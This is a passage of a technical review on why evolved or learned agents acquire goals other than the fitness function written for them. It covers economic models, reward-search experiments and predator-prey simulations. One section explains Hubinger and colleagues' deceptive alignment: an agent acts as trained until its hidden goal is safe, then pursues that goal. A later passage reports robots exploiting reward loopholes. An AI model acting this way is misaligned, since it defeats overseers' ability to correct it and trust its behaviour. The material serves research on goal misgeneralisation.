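Rayo and Robson also show that the designer can fix the problem by adding to fitness a term that rates the individual's own action, with s built into the term. The individual then likes or dislikes certain actions for their own sake. With this term, the designer can get the best possible choice every time under certain conditions, for example that a higher reading of either kind of information makes a higher true state more likely.

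In the simplest case, a forager must choose how far to travel along a path towards food buried at an unknown distance. Its fitness is minus the square of the distance by which it misses, so a perfect choice scores 0. The evolutionary information, s, gives an estimate of 10 with an error variance of 1. The forager's own senses, t, give an estimate of 14 with an error variance of 3. The best estimate weights each source in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. This gives s a weight of 0.75 and t a weight of 0.25, so the forager should go to 11. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of 0.75, so even the best choice has an expected fitness of −0.75.

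A forager that values only fitness relies on its senses and chooses 14. That is 3 away from the best estimate, so its expected fitness is −9.75. A second forager has a built-in preference for staying near 10. Its utility is its fitness minus three times the square of its distance from 10, where three is 0.75 divided by 0.25. It weighs its senses against this preference and chooses 11.

Now suppose the world changes so that s carries no information, and the forager's senses point to 20.

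| World | Forager | Choice | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| s informative, t = 14 | Values only fitness | 14 | −9.75 |
| s informative, t = 14 | Also values closeness to 10 | 11 | −0.75 |
| s uninformative, t = 20 | Values only fitness | 20 | −3 |
| s uninformative, t = 20 | Also values closeness to 10 | 12.5 | −59.25 |

In the new world, the second forager correctly expects the food to be at about 20, and it can work out that stopping at 12.5 will greatly reduce its fitness. It stops there anyway because it likes being near 10. It made the same kind of sacrifice in the old world when it went to 11 instead of 14, even though the expected fitness, judged from its senses alone, was −12 at 11 and −3 at 14. There the sacrifice raised its fitness on average, because its taste for being near 10 reflected information about the food's location that its senses lacked.

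Nobody wrote "stay near 10" into the fitness function, so this is an unwritten goal, and in the old world selection would favour it over valuing fitness alone. But the forager's choices alone don't show that it has this goal. A forager that valued only fitness, and was born believing that food lies around 10, would also choose 11 in the old world and 12.5 in the new one. If both learn from evidence that the old pattern no longer holds, the forager with the belief will go to 20, while the one with the taste for staying near 10 will still stop at 12.5.

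Rayo and Robson's model is weaker when applied to artificial evolution because it assumes that selection can shape tastes but can't supply beliefs. That is reasonable for facts about immune systems, but mutation in an evolved neural network alters connection strengths, which could encode the same information as either a taste or a belief. The model also leaves out the evolutionary process. It lets the designer pick the best utility function, so the result may differ from what a given run of mutation and selection would find.

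### Why better-informed agents need fewer tastes

The strength of the taste depends on how much more precise s is than t. In the forager's utility, the penalty for straying from 10 is weighted by the variance of t divided by the variance of s, which is 3. If the forager's senses improved until the variance of t was 1/3, the best weight would fall from 3 to 1/3. With perfect senses it would be zero. In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) argue that the strength of a taste reflects how ignorant the individual is of a thing's significance. They reject the common view that people want things in proportion to what those things contribute to fitness.

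A hike across Baffin Island illustrates the idea. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers pose the greater danger overall because hikers meet so many of them. A built-in fear can be enough to keep hikers away from bears, since there is hardly ever a good reason to approach one. But hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether to cross a particular one that day depends on things only they can see.

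Designers who give their evolving agents good information about what earns a high score should therefore need to worry less about built-in proxies, but only if the agents have that information while selection is shaping their tastes. Suppose the forager with a taste for 10 later discovers s for itself. It now correctly believes that the food is at about 11, but it still likes being near 10, so it goes to 10.25. Its expected fitness falls from −0.75 to about −1.31 because it has counted the same evidence twice, once as a belief and once as a taste.

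Evolved tastes can also become outdated while selection is still shaping them. When agents evolve together, each agent's best behaviour depends on what the others do, so the reward that would best serve fitness keeps changing. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* points out that in a simulation, unlike in nature, designers can give agents a fixed reward for the survival and reproduction of their genes. The reward then doesn't need to evolve, but the agents still have to learn which behaviour earns it.

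### Tastes that correct mistakes

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *Information, evolution and utility* (2006). Their agent does receive information about everything that matters, but it can't process it all correctly. It decides whether to accept an option, such as a meal that is risky to obtain, by estimating its chance of success if it accepts and if it refuses. It must use the same rule to turn evidence into both estimates, even if one kind of evidence is much less reliable. Selection can't build in a separate rule for each situation, but it can add a liking for the act of accepting.

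The main result is that the agent's liking for the action itself should be just strong enough to leave the agent undecided in exactly those cases where a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would be undecided. If the agent already judges those borderline cases correctly, the best strength is zero, and the agent should care only about success. Otherwise, it does better with some liking for the action.

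In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the chance of success from accepting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The chance of success from refusing is always one third, but the agent's evidence about it is pure noise. An agent that cares only about success accepts whenever the chance it sees for accepting exceeds its noisy estimate for refusing, and it succeeds half the time. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that the agent does best if it also values accepting itself, a third as much as it values success. This raises the success rate to about 52.5%. An agent that knew the true chance from refusing would reach about 55.6%, so the taste for accepting recovers a bit less than half of the success lost to ignorance. In Rayo and Robson's model, by contrast, the right taste recovers all of it.

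An agent might overestimate an option's benefit on average and still do better with a built-in liking for it, because the liking matters only when it changes the agent's decision. Suppose the true benefit is 0.1 plus a fifth of the agent's estimate. When the agent estimates 0.6, the true benefit is only 0.22, but the agent is still right to accept. When it estimates −0.3, the true benefit is 0.04, and the agent wrongly refuses. The best liking here adds 0.5 to the estimate, so that the agent refuses only when its estimate is below −0.5, where the true benefit is negative. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that the urge to blink works this way, since people rarely have good evidence that they should stop blinking.

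The best strength for a taste can also depend on which options are available. An early human might have judged fairly well whether a hunting trip was worth the risk, but not whether famine would come next year. Suppose the best liking for steak is 0.2 when the person is deciding whether to hunt and 0.5 when a steak is already at hand. A single fixed liking can't be both, but selection can combine a liking of 0.2 with a discomfort of 0.3 at leaving an available steak uneaten. The person then finds steak harder to resist once it is in front of them, and might avoid restaurants for that reason. An evolved agent's goals may therefore not be a fixed ranking of outcomes, so a test that presents an outcome in only one setting can be misleading about how much the agent wants it.

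Samuelson and Swinkels also mention moths, which seem to have a built-in taste for flying towards light. They presume that light brings moths into contact with other moths, a benefit that a moth can't assess. As with the forager, the taste stands in for something the animal doesn't know.

Both economic models assume an agent that already weighs up options and maximises something. They show that if selection produces such an agent, and the agent can't get or use all the relevant information, then it will usually do better by valuing other things as well as fitness than by valuing fitness alone. They don't show that every evolved agent will have unwritten goals. Singh and colleagues studied the same question for agents that learn by trial and error, in the search described above for the reward that makes such an agent fittest.

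### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues describe the same gap in machine learning. They call the training process the base optimiser and its scoring rule the base objective. If training produces a network that searches for good plans, they call the network a mesa-optimiser and the criterion it uses the mesa-objective. In artificial evolution, the base objective is the fitness function and the mesa-objective is the evolved agent's own goal. They write the relationship in two lines:

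θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ stands for the network's settings and π for its behaviour. In the top line, training searches for the settings whose behaviour scores best on the base objective. In the bottom line, the network selects the behaviour that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa, which doesn't appear in the top line. Training affects the network's goal only through behaviour, so when two goals produce the same behaviour, training doesn't determine which one the network acquires.

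Several of their reasons for expecting a mismatch resemble the economists'. An agent with a goal such as avoiding pain does not have to work out each time how pain would affect its fitness. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to realise that a stubbed toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later before it had a reason to avoid one. Training that penalises slow computation should therefore favour such proxy goals. A preference for short descriptions should favour them too, because food and pain relate directly to what the senses detect, whereas an innate goal of spreading one's genes would need a built-in model of genes.

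They suggest that whether training produces an internal search depends on how varied the tasks are. In their toy model, training has a fixed budget P, divided between tuning responses to N tasks and building a search that works for all of them. A search of strength x uses f(x) of the budget, and the best x maximises (P − f(x))/N + x. If P is 100 and f(x) is x squared, the best strength is 1 when there are two tasks and 5 when there are ten. More tasks favour a stronger search because tuning has to be spread over all of them, while a search can concentrate on whichever one comes up. Varied tasks help a designer tell goals apart, but they may also make the system more likely to have goals.

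Varied environments become less effective at separating goals as the intended goal grows more complicated. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that training finds goals with shorter descriptions more easily, so for each simpler rival, a designer would need an environment where it leads to worse behaviour than the intended goal. If the intended goal takes 20 binary digits to describe, about a million shorter descriptions could compete with it, and at 30 digits there are about a billion. These counts somewhat overstate the difficulty, because one environment can expose many rivals. If each new environment exposed half of the remaining rivals, about 20 environments would eliminate a million. But the designer has to think of such environments, and the buttons and lamps show that some rivals look identical unless somebody thinks to unplug the lamp.

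Better information can also make an agent behave worse from the designer's point of view. In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, a cleaning robot wants to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. In another example, a system understands what training rewards but doesn't value it. An agent in a small grid is trained to reach corner A but wants to reach corner B. It will go through the task five times, and if it goes to B in either of the first two attempts, training will change its goal to A. An agent that knows all this does best by going to A twice and then to B three times, since going to B straight away would get it there only once. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

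The example complicates the conclusion that informed agents need fewer proxies. Rayo and Robson say that a fully informed agent can value fitness directly. But if it also cares about what happens after selection ends, it can score just as well while valuing something else, because it understands that a high score lets it survive. Better information then removes the advantage of having a proxy but doesn't make selection favor agents that value fitness. According to *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, more varied training also makes a system likelier to reason about how to earn reward, although acting to please the grader is different from deceiving it to protect another goal.

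Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments and argued mainly about systems more advanced than those of 2019. They assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, although they conceded that search might not guarantee one. Their two-line formula also assumes that the network finds the best possible behaviour for its own goal, which no real network does. An evolved controller made entirely of reflexes could satisfy the top line of the formula and contain nothing that corresponds to the bottom line. The toy model of task variety assumes that every task needs a completely different solution and that building a search takes the same effort however many tasks there are. Hubinger and colleagues offered human evolution as an analogy, and to some extent as proof that such a mismatch can occur, but they didn't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

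## Experiments that search for the best reward under a written fitness function

Rayo and Robson proved that an agent with incomplete information usually does better if it values things besides fitness, but they assumed the agent already knows how to pick its best action. Singh and colleagues studied simulated animals that start out knowing nothing and learn by trial and error. They wrote a fitness function, gave the same learner thousands of different rewards, and recorded which reward led to the highest fitness.

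### The optimal reward

Their framework has four parts: a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could learn from, a range of environments, and a fitness function F. The agent spends one lifetime in an environment, learning from a reward r. This produces a history h, the full record of what the agent observed and did, and F turns the history into a score. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score across environments:

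r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

The calculation has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent learns to act in one environment. In the outer loop, the search compares rewards by the fitness they lead to. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the general pattern for combining evolution with reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues' agents pass on nothing they have learned, so the reward can capture only what stays the same across environments.

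The candidates include fitness-based rewards, which distinguish only between events that raise fitness and everything else. By definition, therefore, the optimal reward can't do worse than a fitness-based one. The experiments were needed to find out whether another reward does better, by how much, and what it rewards the agent for.

### Water that earns no points

In the first experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, which walls divided into four connected rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and their positions changed only between lifetimes. Eating ended the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added a point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness itself, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step.

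The agent used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries a random one. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each candidate consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. They compared 3,240 candidates over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. These values won:

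| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In a fitness-based reward, the two numbers in each row would be equal. Under the winning reward, a hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 for every step it spends thirsty. When Singh and colleagues sorted all the candidates by the size of this penalty, fitness peaked at 0.04, and every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst for far longer than the winner did, but they put so much weight on this that the agent didn't eat often enough.

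Not every number that a search returns should be read as a motive. The bottom row of the table looks like a preference for being thirsty after a meal, but Singh and colleagues left that row out of their penalty because the agent was almost always hungry.

Some of the winning reward's advantage was unrelated to water. The simplest fitness-based rewards, which are positive when the agent is fed and zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues think this is because the agent's value estimates start near zero. If ordinary steps give a slightly negative reward, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than actions it hasn't, so it explores. A reward with no negative values doesn't have this effect. Fitness-based rewards that can go below zero are a fairer comparison, and the best thirst-penalising rewards beat those as well.

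### Opening boxes before it pays

In the second experiment, the same kind of grid held two boxes, each in a corner. When the agent opened a closed box, the box stayed half-open for one step. The agent could eat the food inside during that step, after which the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal was worth one point. The reward could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, which gave about 54,000 candidate rewards.

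In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime, so no agent could gain fitness in that half, whatever its reward. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Being fed earned 0.3 with one box open and 0.5 with both open. During the foodless half, a half-open box therefore gave the agent the highest reward available, and it learned where the boxes were and how to open them. When food appeared, the agent began eating at close to its full rate. An agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

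This behaviour helps distinguish an unwritten goal from an instrumental one. The agent opened empty boxes because its reward favoured opening them. It could not have been doing so to get food, because it had never eaten and nothing had taught it that boxes could contain food. The search favoured that reward because it led to meals thousands of steps later.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues report the best reward for a second version of the experiment, in which food was available throughout the agent's 10,000-step lifetime. Even so, this reward gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box, so opening a box was rewarding in itself. They compare this to play and curiosity in animals, and argue that no sharp line separates such motives from hunger. In nature, eating is also only a predictor of reproductive success, though a more direct one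 than play.

### Why a limited learner needs other rewards

An agent that gets a reward only for eating has to drink, cross the grid and eat before it receives any sign that drinking was worthwhile. Q-learning has to pass this information back through the steps before the meal. A penalty for thirst gives the agent useful feedback as soon as it drinks. Singh and colleagues say that a simple fitness-based reward would be sufficient with enough time, an unchanging world and a learning method that always finds the best behaviour, but their agents did not live long enough for that.

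Engineers often speed up learning with shaping rewards, extra rewards designed not to change which behaviour is best. The effect of these rewards wears off as the agent learns. The winning rewards in these experiments last for the agent's whole life and can change which behaviour is best. In the boxes world, a temporary bonus for opening boxes might have worn off before the food arrived.

Singh and colleagues also tested an agent that plans. They put a simulated bird on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The bird could detect a worm only by standing on its square. It built a model of the world from experience and used it to plan, with no limit on how far ahead. The model did not account for where the bird had already looked, so it kept predicting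 worms where the bird had once found them.

The reward had two parts, one for being fed and one for novelty. Novelty was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation.

| Reward | Weight on being fed | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

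The bird did far worse with the fitness-based reward than with random movement, because it got stuck following its own bad predictions. A large reward for novelty kept it searching the corridors.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) then varied how far ahead the bird could plan, this time letting it see the worm from anywhere. A bird that can't plan at all moves randomly whatever its reward is. A bird that can plan eight steps ahead can always find a route to the worm, so no reward beats the fitness-based one. Between these extremes the novelty reward helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. As in Rayo and Robson's model, the need for other rewards disappears once the agent is good enough, but when the agent starts as a very weak planner, some improvements in planning make a separate reward more useful.

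In another of the test worlds, the agent's sensors could not tell apart the two squares of a dark room. With a fitness-based reward, the agent kept entering and leaving by the same side, each time predicting that it would come out on the other. The best reward penalised being in places where the agent's predictions had been wrong, and with it the agent took the long way round. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 under the fitness-based reward.

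Sorg and colleagues moved this reward to a world with no dark room but with a large fan that blew the agent away from the worm. With this reward, the agent got 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 for the best reward found in that world and 0.0335 for the fitness-based reward. An aversion to unpredictable places thus helped the agent with an obstacle that the original search had not included. But avoiding the fan was also good for fitness, so the result doesn't show what the agent would do if its aversion lowered its fitness.

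Sorg and colleagues had built those worlds themselves, so they also tried a standard problem in which an agent must swing a two-part arm above a line. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every setting of the agent's learning system except the coarsest.

### Evolving the reward

Singh and colleagues tried every combination on a preset list, which quickly becomes impractical as the list grows. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, instead used genetic programming, a form of artificial evolution in which each candidate is a small computer program. Each of their programs calculated a reward. They expected reward search to be most useful when agents face a range of environments, a changing environment, or short lives.

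Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that in the hungry-thirsty world, evolved programs that read only hunger and thirst did better than the best reward from the exhaustive search, because they weren't limited to preset values. When the programs could also read the agent's position, evolution fell behind for about ten generations but ended slightly ahead. Adding two or four variables containing random numbers slowed evolution only a little, which suggests that it can pick out the relevant features unaided.

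More recent systems have a language model write the reward as code. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, use essentially the same equation as Singh and colleagues on ten tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, including stacking blocks and catching objects. With success itself as the reward, the hands succeeded only 1.4% of the time on average, because a hand that almost never succeeds by chance has almost nothing to learn from. Six search methods, each testing up to 128 rewards per task, found rewards that raised the average to between 64% and 92%. One of these methods, REvolve, keeps a population of rewards and has a language model mutate and combine them; it reached 65.5%. The best result came from a language model agent that could look through the full record of earlier attempts.

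*EvoNav* (2026) uses a language model to mutate and recombine rewards for robot navigation. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar process to evolve an agent's learning rule, so designers can leave more than the reward to selection.

Unlike random mutation, a language model given the task description starts with a good approximation of what people want, and it usually writes rewards that people can read, with, for example, one term for reaching a button and another for pressing it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of these methods and reports that most of the rewards are weighted sums and that later rounds of search mainly adjust the weights. A designer can therefore check which behavior such a reward encourages before using it, which is much harder with a goal encoded in an evolved network.

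But a readable reward can still produce bad behaviour if the score guiding the search is poor. Two of the researchers who made that comparison watched recordings of the trained robots. On walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the researchers judged all nine unnatural. A simulated robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. These robots exploited loopholes, which isn't evidence that they had an unwritten goal.

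### From a reward to a goal

Singh and colleagues chose which features a reward could use, so the search could not have found a reward for anything they left out. They included thirst in the first experiment, and in the bird's world they included novelty because they expected it to encourage exploration. For the boxes world, they picked the candidate values after some experience with it, and they set the rate at which the boxes closed so that running between the two boxes would be worthwhile. The search could still have ignored thirst or rewarded it, since the designers had not ruled out either option.

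Testing more rewards doesn't remove this limit. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the exhaustive search with 312,130 rewards in each of two environments, but the designers again supplied the ingredients: terms for food, expectation and comparison, and models of pain. Niekum's evolved programs had more freedom, though they too could read only the variables he gave them. People also wrote the fitness function in all of these studies. Other researchers have let rewards evolve in worlds where only births and deaths determine what gets copied.

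The early worlds were also tiny, with 9 or 36 squares in the main experiments, but the robot experiments show that the gap between fitness and the best reward persists in harder tasks. An exhaustive search can find a winning reward that mutation and selection would miss, though Niekum's results make this problem less serious for the hungry-thirsty world.

A bigger difficulty is that an agent does not necessarily pursue what it is rewarded for. The Q-learning agent stores a number for each action in each situation. If someone moved the water midway through its life, it would at first walk to the old place, as it would if it were acting from habit. The bird is a better candidate for having a goal, since it uses its reward to compare possible futures and acts on the comparison. Changing the reward changed the bird's behaviour, which is the kind of evidence a test for an internal evaluator needs.

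Singh and colleagues did not test whether the bird would give up food for novelty, but their published weights suggest that it might. If each new worm appeared on the same square as the last, the fittest behaviour would be to stay there and eat at every step. An action repeated at every step has a novelty of zero, so the bird would earn a reward of 0.147 per step. If it instead paced back and forth between two other squares, it would repeat each move every second step, for a novelty of 0.5 and a reward of about 0.49 per step. A bird that maximised its reward would therefore leave the worms and pace.

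The winning reward in the hungry-thirsty world would have a different effect in a similar test. If thirst no longer prevented eating, an agent that stayed at the food and ate constantly would earn at least 0.5 per step, while it would lose reward on every step of a trip to the water. Once it had learned this, it would stop drinking. Both searches found a reward for something the fitness function left out, but only the bird's reward gives it enough weight to compete with food.

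## Experiments in simulated worlds with only birth and death

In the reward searches, people wrote a fitness function and could compare each winning reward with it. Under implicit selection, they write only the rules of a world, such as how much energy food provides, how much energy movement uses and how much energy an agent needs before it is likely to have offspring. Agents that gather energy well live longer and leave more copies. In his book *Out of Control*, the journalist Kevin Kelly quotes the computer scientist David Ackley, who looked for the "dumbest, least informative teacher" that anything could learn from and settled on death.

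### Inherited likes and dislikes

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) built a world with walls, predators, plants to eat and trees to hide in, and gave each agent two small neural networks. The action network chose which way to move. The evaluation network took in what the agent could see, its health and its energy, and returned one number for how good the situation was.

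*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) explains how the two networks worked together. At each step, the agent compared its current rating with the previous one. If the rating had gone up, learning made the last action more likely, and if it had gone down, less likely. Agents inherited the starting settings of both networks, with mutations, but learning changed only the action network. The evaluation network stayed the same throughout the agent's life, so it amounted to a set of inborn likes and dislikes.

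One judgement that evolved was that being near food is good. In early generations, the genes behind it hardly varied across the population, while the genes for the starting action network varied more. Selection apparently removed agents whose judgement of food had mutated, because they could not learn to approach it. Later in the run, the pattern reversed. Agents were now born approaching food, so they no longer needed the judgement that had taught their ancestors to do it, and its genes began to vary. Ackley and Littman saw this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that animals once had to learn gradually becomes inborn.

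Harmful judgements could also survive. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) describes another effect from the original study, called shielding, in which a well-adapted action network protects a badly adapted evaluation network from selection. For example, an agent might be born fleeing from predators but rate being near one as good. Its learning pushes it towards predators, but if learning is slow and its inborn tendency to flee is strong, the bad judgement rarely harms it.

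In Rayo and Robson's model, selection favours a taste because it is useful, but in Ackley and Littman's world a judgement could also change because selection had stopped acting on it. An agent might then forage well while its evaluation network favoured something irrelevant or dangerous, and the problem would appear only when a change in the world forced the agent to learn again.

The evidence for these effects is thin. Mitchell and Forrest noted that nobody had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in this world or measured its strength. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo added that the original study reported few of its settings and no statistical tests. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

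| Agents | Average time until the population died out (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learn and evolve | 1,075 |
| Learn only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Move at random | 864 |
| Evolve only | 837 |

In the original study too, agents that both learned and evolved came first, with those that only learned close behind and those that only evolved far behind. In the rebuilt world, evolution added only about 6% to the survival time of agents that learned, and alone did no better than random movement. But the new trials lasted 2,000 steps, which leaves little time for evolution, while the original study followed populations for more than three million. The new trials therefore support the ranking but do not test what happened to the judgements.

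Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced both networks with short lists of graded if-then rules. Populations of these agents lasted 1,277 steps on average. Such rules could make an agent's likes and dislikes easier to read directly, but Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo left that for later work.

In *Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev (2001) gave their agents two needs, energy and reproduction, each with a number for how pressing it was. The agents evolved purposeful behaviour and a simple hierarchy in their control systems. Because the researchers chose both needs, the experiment shows that evolution can make use of motives that designers write down, but it provides little evidence about whether evolution can produce new ones.

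### A reward for wasted effort

Ackley and Littman's agents inherited behaviour as well as judgements, which makes it hard to tell what effect the judgements had. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024), evolution could change only the reward. Each newborn started with a random neural network and had to learn everything by reinforcement learning.

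Their agents were discs that pushed themselves around a walled area. Eating a food item added one unit of energy, while staying alive and moving both used energy up. The chance of dying rose with age and with low energy, and the chance of having a child rose with energy. A child took 40% of its parent's energy and inherited two numbers, with mutations, which set its reward at every step:

reward = (food weight × items eaten) + (0.01 × movement weight × effort)

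Kanagawa and Doya expected the food weight to become positive and the movement weight negative, like pleasure in eating and fatigue from moving. Each run began with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero, and lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. They ran the standard world five times with different random seeds, so the rules were the same but chance events differed.

A liking for food evolved in all five runs, and most food weights exceeded 4 on a scale with a maximum of 10. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two, where agents got a reward for effort that used up their energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that this reward helps newborns, which have not yet eaten and need a reason to explore, but hinders them once they know how to forage.

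The reward for effort could easily outweigh the reward for food. An average agent in the standard world ate about one item every 1,000 steps. At the maximum food weight of 10, that item gives a reward of 10. If the same agent has a movement weight of 5, 1,000 steps of full effort give a reward of 0.01 × 5 × 1,000 = 50, counting full effort as 1.

Some of the split between runs may be due to chance. Kanagawa and Doya simulated mutation without selection and found that the weights eventually spread towards the extremes in every direction. If selection didn't affect the movement weight, three negative runs and two positive ones would be unremarkable. But the negative weights all stayed small, which suggests selection against agents whose reward penalized movement so heavily that they didn't look for food. And in a world where the food supply kept moving from corner to corner, the movement weight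 came out mostly negative in all five runs, which would happen only once in 32 times if either sign were equally likely. This world was about as hard to live in as the standard one, so the location of the food seems to have changed which reward evolved.

Two further experiments added a second food, which provided a fifth of the usual energy in one and was poisonous and took energy away in the other. Agents could tell the second food from the normal one. Even so, the weight for the poor food ranged from mostly negative to positive, and the weight for poison was positive in most runs. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that selection keeps the most important reward stable but allows less important ones to vary. An evolved agent could thus reliably like what keeps it alive and also have other likings that differ arbitrarily from run to run.

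Even the liking for food depended on scarcity. In a smaller area with the same food supply, agents ate about four and a half times as much per step, and their food weights stayed only slightly above zero. When food is that easy to find, an agent can reproduce without liking it.

### Prey that like predators

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) added a second species. Prey ate the food, and predators ate prey, gaining 60% of the prey's energy. Both species again learned their behaviour from scratch and inherited only reward weights. These weights now covered seeing prey and seeing predators, as well as eating and effort. The rewards for seeing prey or predators grew as the nearest animal of that kind came closer, and any of the weights could be positive or negative.

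Kanagawa and Doya use the word "fear" for a negative weight on seeing predators. They argue that prey need to inherit it because an animal cannot learn from its own death. Fear makes a predator's approach unpleasant while there is still time to turn away. The penalty for thirst in the hungry-thirsty experiment worked similarly, giving the agent feedback long before its next meal.

Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard version with five seeds for 10.24 million steps each, which covered between 473 and 501 generations of prey. In three runs, most prey evolved fear. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong positive reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to the prey protecting themselves by staying in groups, which reduced each individual's need to avoid predators. The predators in these two runs had almost no reward for seeing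 prey, perhaps because they didn't need one when prey came to them.

Both kinds of prey could also coexist in the same world. In one of the runs where fear eventually dominated, the family tree of the prey split in two after about five million steps. One lineage mostly liked seeing predators and gathered in larger groups. The other feared predators, was more often alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The fearful lineage became the larger one between eight and nine million steps. Prey with opposite responses to predators also coexisted in the other four runs.

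These lineages are good evidence that the reward changed what the animals did. No prey inherited any behaviour, and both lineages lived under the same rules among the same predators, so their inherited weights are the obvious explanation for the difference. However, animals may also learn different habits if they grow up among different neighbours.

The weights also suggest that company could matter more to a sociable prey than food. Food regrew at most once every two steps and had to feed about 350 prey, so each could eat on average at most once every 700 steps. The reward for seeing a neighbour arrives at every step. The formula multiplies it by 0.1, and a neighbour at middling distance might give a sensor reading of 0.5. If the two weights are equal, this adds up over 700 steps to 0.1 × 0.5 × 700 = 35 times the reward for one meal. Kanagawa and Doya did not test whether such a prey would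 stay with its group if the food were elsewhere.

Changing the simulated world changed the mix of rewards that evolved. When predators had wider mouths and could catch prey from more angles, the prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger liking for company. Adding food increased the number of predators and left slightly fewer prey, most of which had a positive reward for seeing predators. A designer who added food to help the prey would probably not have predicted this result.

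Surprisingly, when predators had wide mouths, their weight for eating became negative in most runs, so they found eating unpleasant even though they needed it to survive. They could still feed, because a predator in this world eats any prey that touches its mouth. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of eating prevented overhunting. In one run where the predators had strong rewards for eating and for seeing prey, the prey population collapsed and the predators died out.

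Ackley had noticed a similar conflict between individual and population. According to *Out of Control*, he edited the genes of his evolved creatures so that they could use resources they had been ignoring. As individuals, the edited creatures did better than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted they would last more than 300 generations.

### Pits that marked the food

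To find out whether any danger would produce fear, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with pits that stayed in one place. An agent that fell into a pit lost 10 units of energy. Prey generally needed 10 to 20 units to survive, so this was a serious loss, but a good forager could recover, and some agents fell in three or four times. In all five runs that lasted to the end, the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits.

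Kanagawa and Doya suspect that food explains this. A lot of food collected around the pits, so an agent that liked pits went where the food was. The pits played the same role as the lamps in the forager example, except that the pits could kill. In the run they examined most closely, many agents died near a pit.

Kanagawa and Doya attribute the contrast with predators to three differences: predators move, they kill outright, and their numbers grow and shrink. The experiment changed all three at once, along with where the food collected, so its results don't show which of these mattered. Researchers could separate some of these factors by using a world with deadly pits and evenly spread food, or by moving the evolved agents to a world where the food grew far from the pits.

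### Same rules, different rewards

The five standard runs of the predator study used the same code and settings, and their starting populations differed only by chance. Prey came to fear predators in some runs and to like them in others, and no one could have known which would happen from reading what the researchers wrote. The written conditions did limit what could evolve, since a liking for food evolved in every run, but they did not determine whether the reward for seeing a predator would be positive or negative.

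The experiments don't establish how often this happens. If two of five runs favour a liking for predators, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate in this world is about 5% to 85%. Kanagawa and Doya also excluded runs in which a population died out. This removed two of the seven pit runs and eight of the thirteen runs with extra food, so the result for rich worlds comes from only the five runs that survived.

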